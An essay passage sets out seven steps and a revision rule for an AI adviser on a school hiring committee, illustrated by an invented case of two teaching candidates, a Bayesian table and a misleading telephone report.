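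2. Speak after the people have committed. Ruth and Omar read out their rankings, both with B first. The AI then reads out its own, and adds that after allowing for two independent colleagues it puts A at only 54%. Tested on people working alone with an AI adviser, and inferred for groups.

3. Ask about the largest contradiction. Omar says that A lost the class's attention in the trial lesson, which is odd for a teacher whose pupils' results keep rising. The AI asks what could explain both, and whether A taught those classes all year. It picks this question because one possible answer would remove its whole case for A. If everyone had agreed, it would instead ask each person for a fact the others might not have. Untested, though teachers on the essay committees valued such questions.

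4. State the dissent once, with evidence. Neither colleague knows the answer, so the AI says that it still ranks A slightly ahead, gives the page with the exam results and points out that B's file has nothing comparable. Inferred: dissent brought more facts into discussion in human groups, and groups tended to reject an AI's facts that they couldn't confirm. Nobody has compared stating a case once with repeating it.

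5. Revise only for a named reason. Ruth says that a unanimous recommendation would look better, and the AI's ranking stays the same. Omar then telephones A's previous school and learns that A took over the classes a few weeks before the exams in both years. The AI moves to B and says that the call is why. Inferred from tests of language models, in which training for firmness alone made models reject good corrections.

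6. Restate once if the group has ignored a serious risk. Suppose B's file has no reference from the most recent school, and nobody responded when the AI mentioned it. The AI raises it again, says what the committee could be missing about B's conduct with pupils, and asks Ruth to record how the school will check. It then stops, because two challenges are its limit. Untested with an AI.

7. Accept the decision and log the disagreement. If Omar had never reached the previous school, the AI would still have ranked A first, and Ruth and Omar would have chosen B. The AI accepts B and records its own ranking, its evidence and the question that nobody answered. Untested, though over several years such a log could show how often the AI's factual claims held up.

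Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and steps that are good individually could work badly together. The seven steps also take time, so the AI should skip the third when it has nothing to find out.

### The revision rule

Under this rule, the AI changes its comparison of two candidates only if it can name one of four things: a new fact, an error in its own reading, a judgement it has not yet counted, or a change in what the school wants. It must also say which of its earlier reasons this affects and give its new probability. The essay committee's AI, by contrast, could give way without hearing a reason, but only when it was already unsure.

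| What the AI hears | Its probability that A is better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says again that she prefers B | Stays at 54% | It has already counted her judgement |
| Ruth says the school must decide today | Stays at 54% | The deadline affects when to accept B, and has no bearing on who teaches better |
| Ruth and Omar both relied on the same colleague's report | Rises to 68% | Their two judgements count as one |
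| A third teacher, also right 65% of the time, separately prefers B | Falls to 38% | This is a new, independent judgement |
| A taught the exam classes for only a few weeks | Falls to 22% | The exam results no longer support A |
| Ruth says care for struggling pupils matters most | The AI starts the comparison again | The school decides what it wants |

The figures are calculated from the invented success rates using Bayes' rule. The direction of each change is more reliable than its size. A real AI would have only rough estimates of the success rates, so it should treat a small calculated change as no change.

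### A reason that turns out to be false

Suppose the secretary at A's previous school looks up the wrong teacher, a colleague with the same surname who took over two classes shortly before their exams. A had taught the classes in the file for both full years. Omar repeats in good faith what he was told.

A reliable member of the group has given the AI a specific new fact that bears directly on its main evidence. The AI follows the revision rule and changes its ranking. All three now put B first, and the agreement looks stronger than before the call. The school hires B, although the AI had been right that A was the better teacher.

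Even if the AI had allowed for the chance that the call was mistaken, it would still have ranked B first, because A's lead was so small that a one-in-eight chance of the call being accurate was enough to overturn it. A stubborn AI would have kept A first and been right, but it would also have dismissed the same call whenever the secretary had the right teacher.

The committee could have caught the error by asking the previous school for A's timetable in writing, which might have taken a day. The AI can suggest this whenever one unconfirmed report reverses its ranking. If there is no time, the log should include the fact that the change to B is based on a single telephone call, so that the governors know what to check before they approve the appointment.
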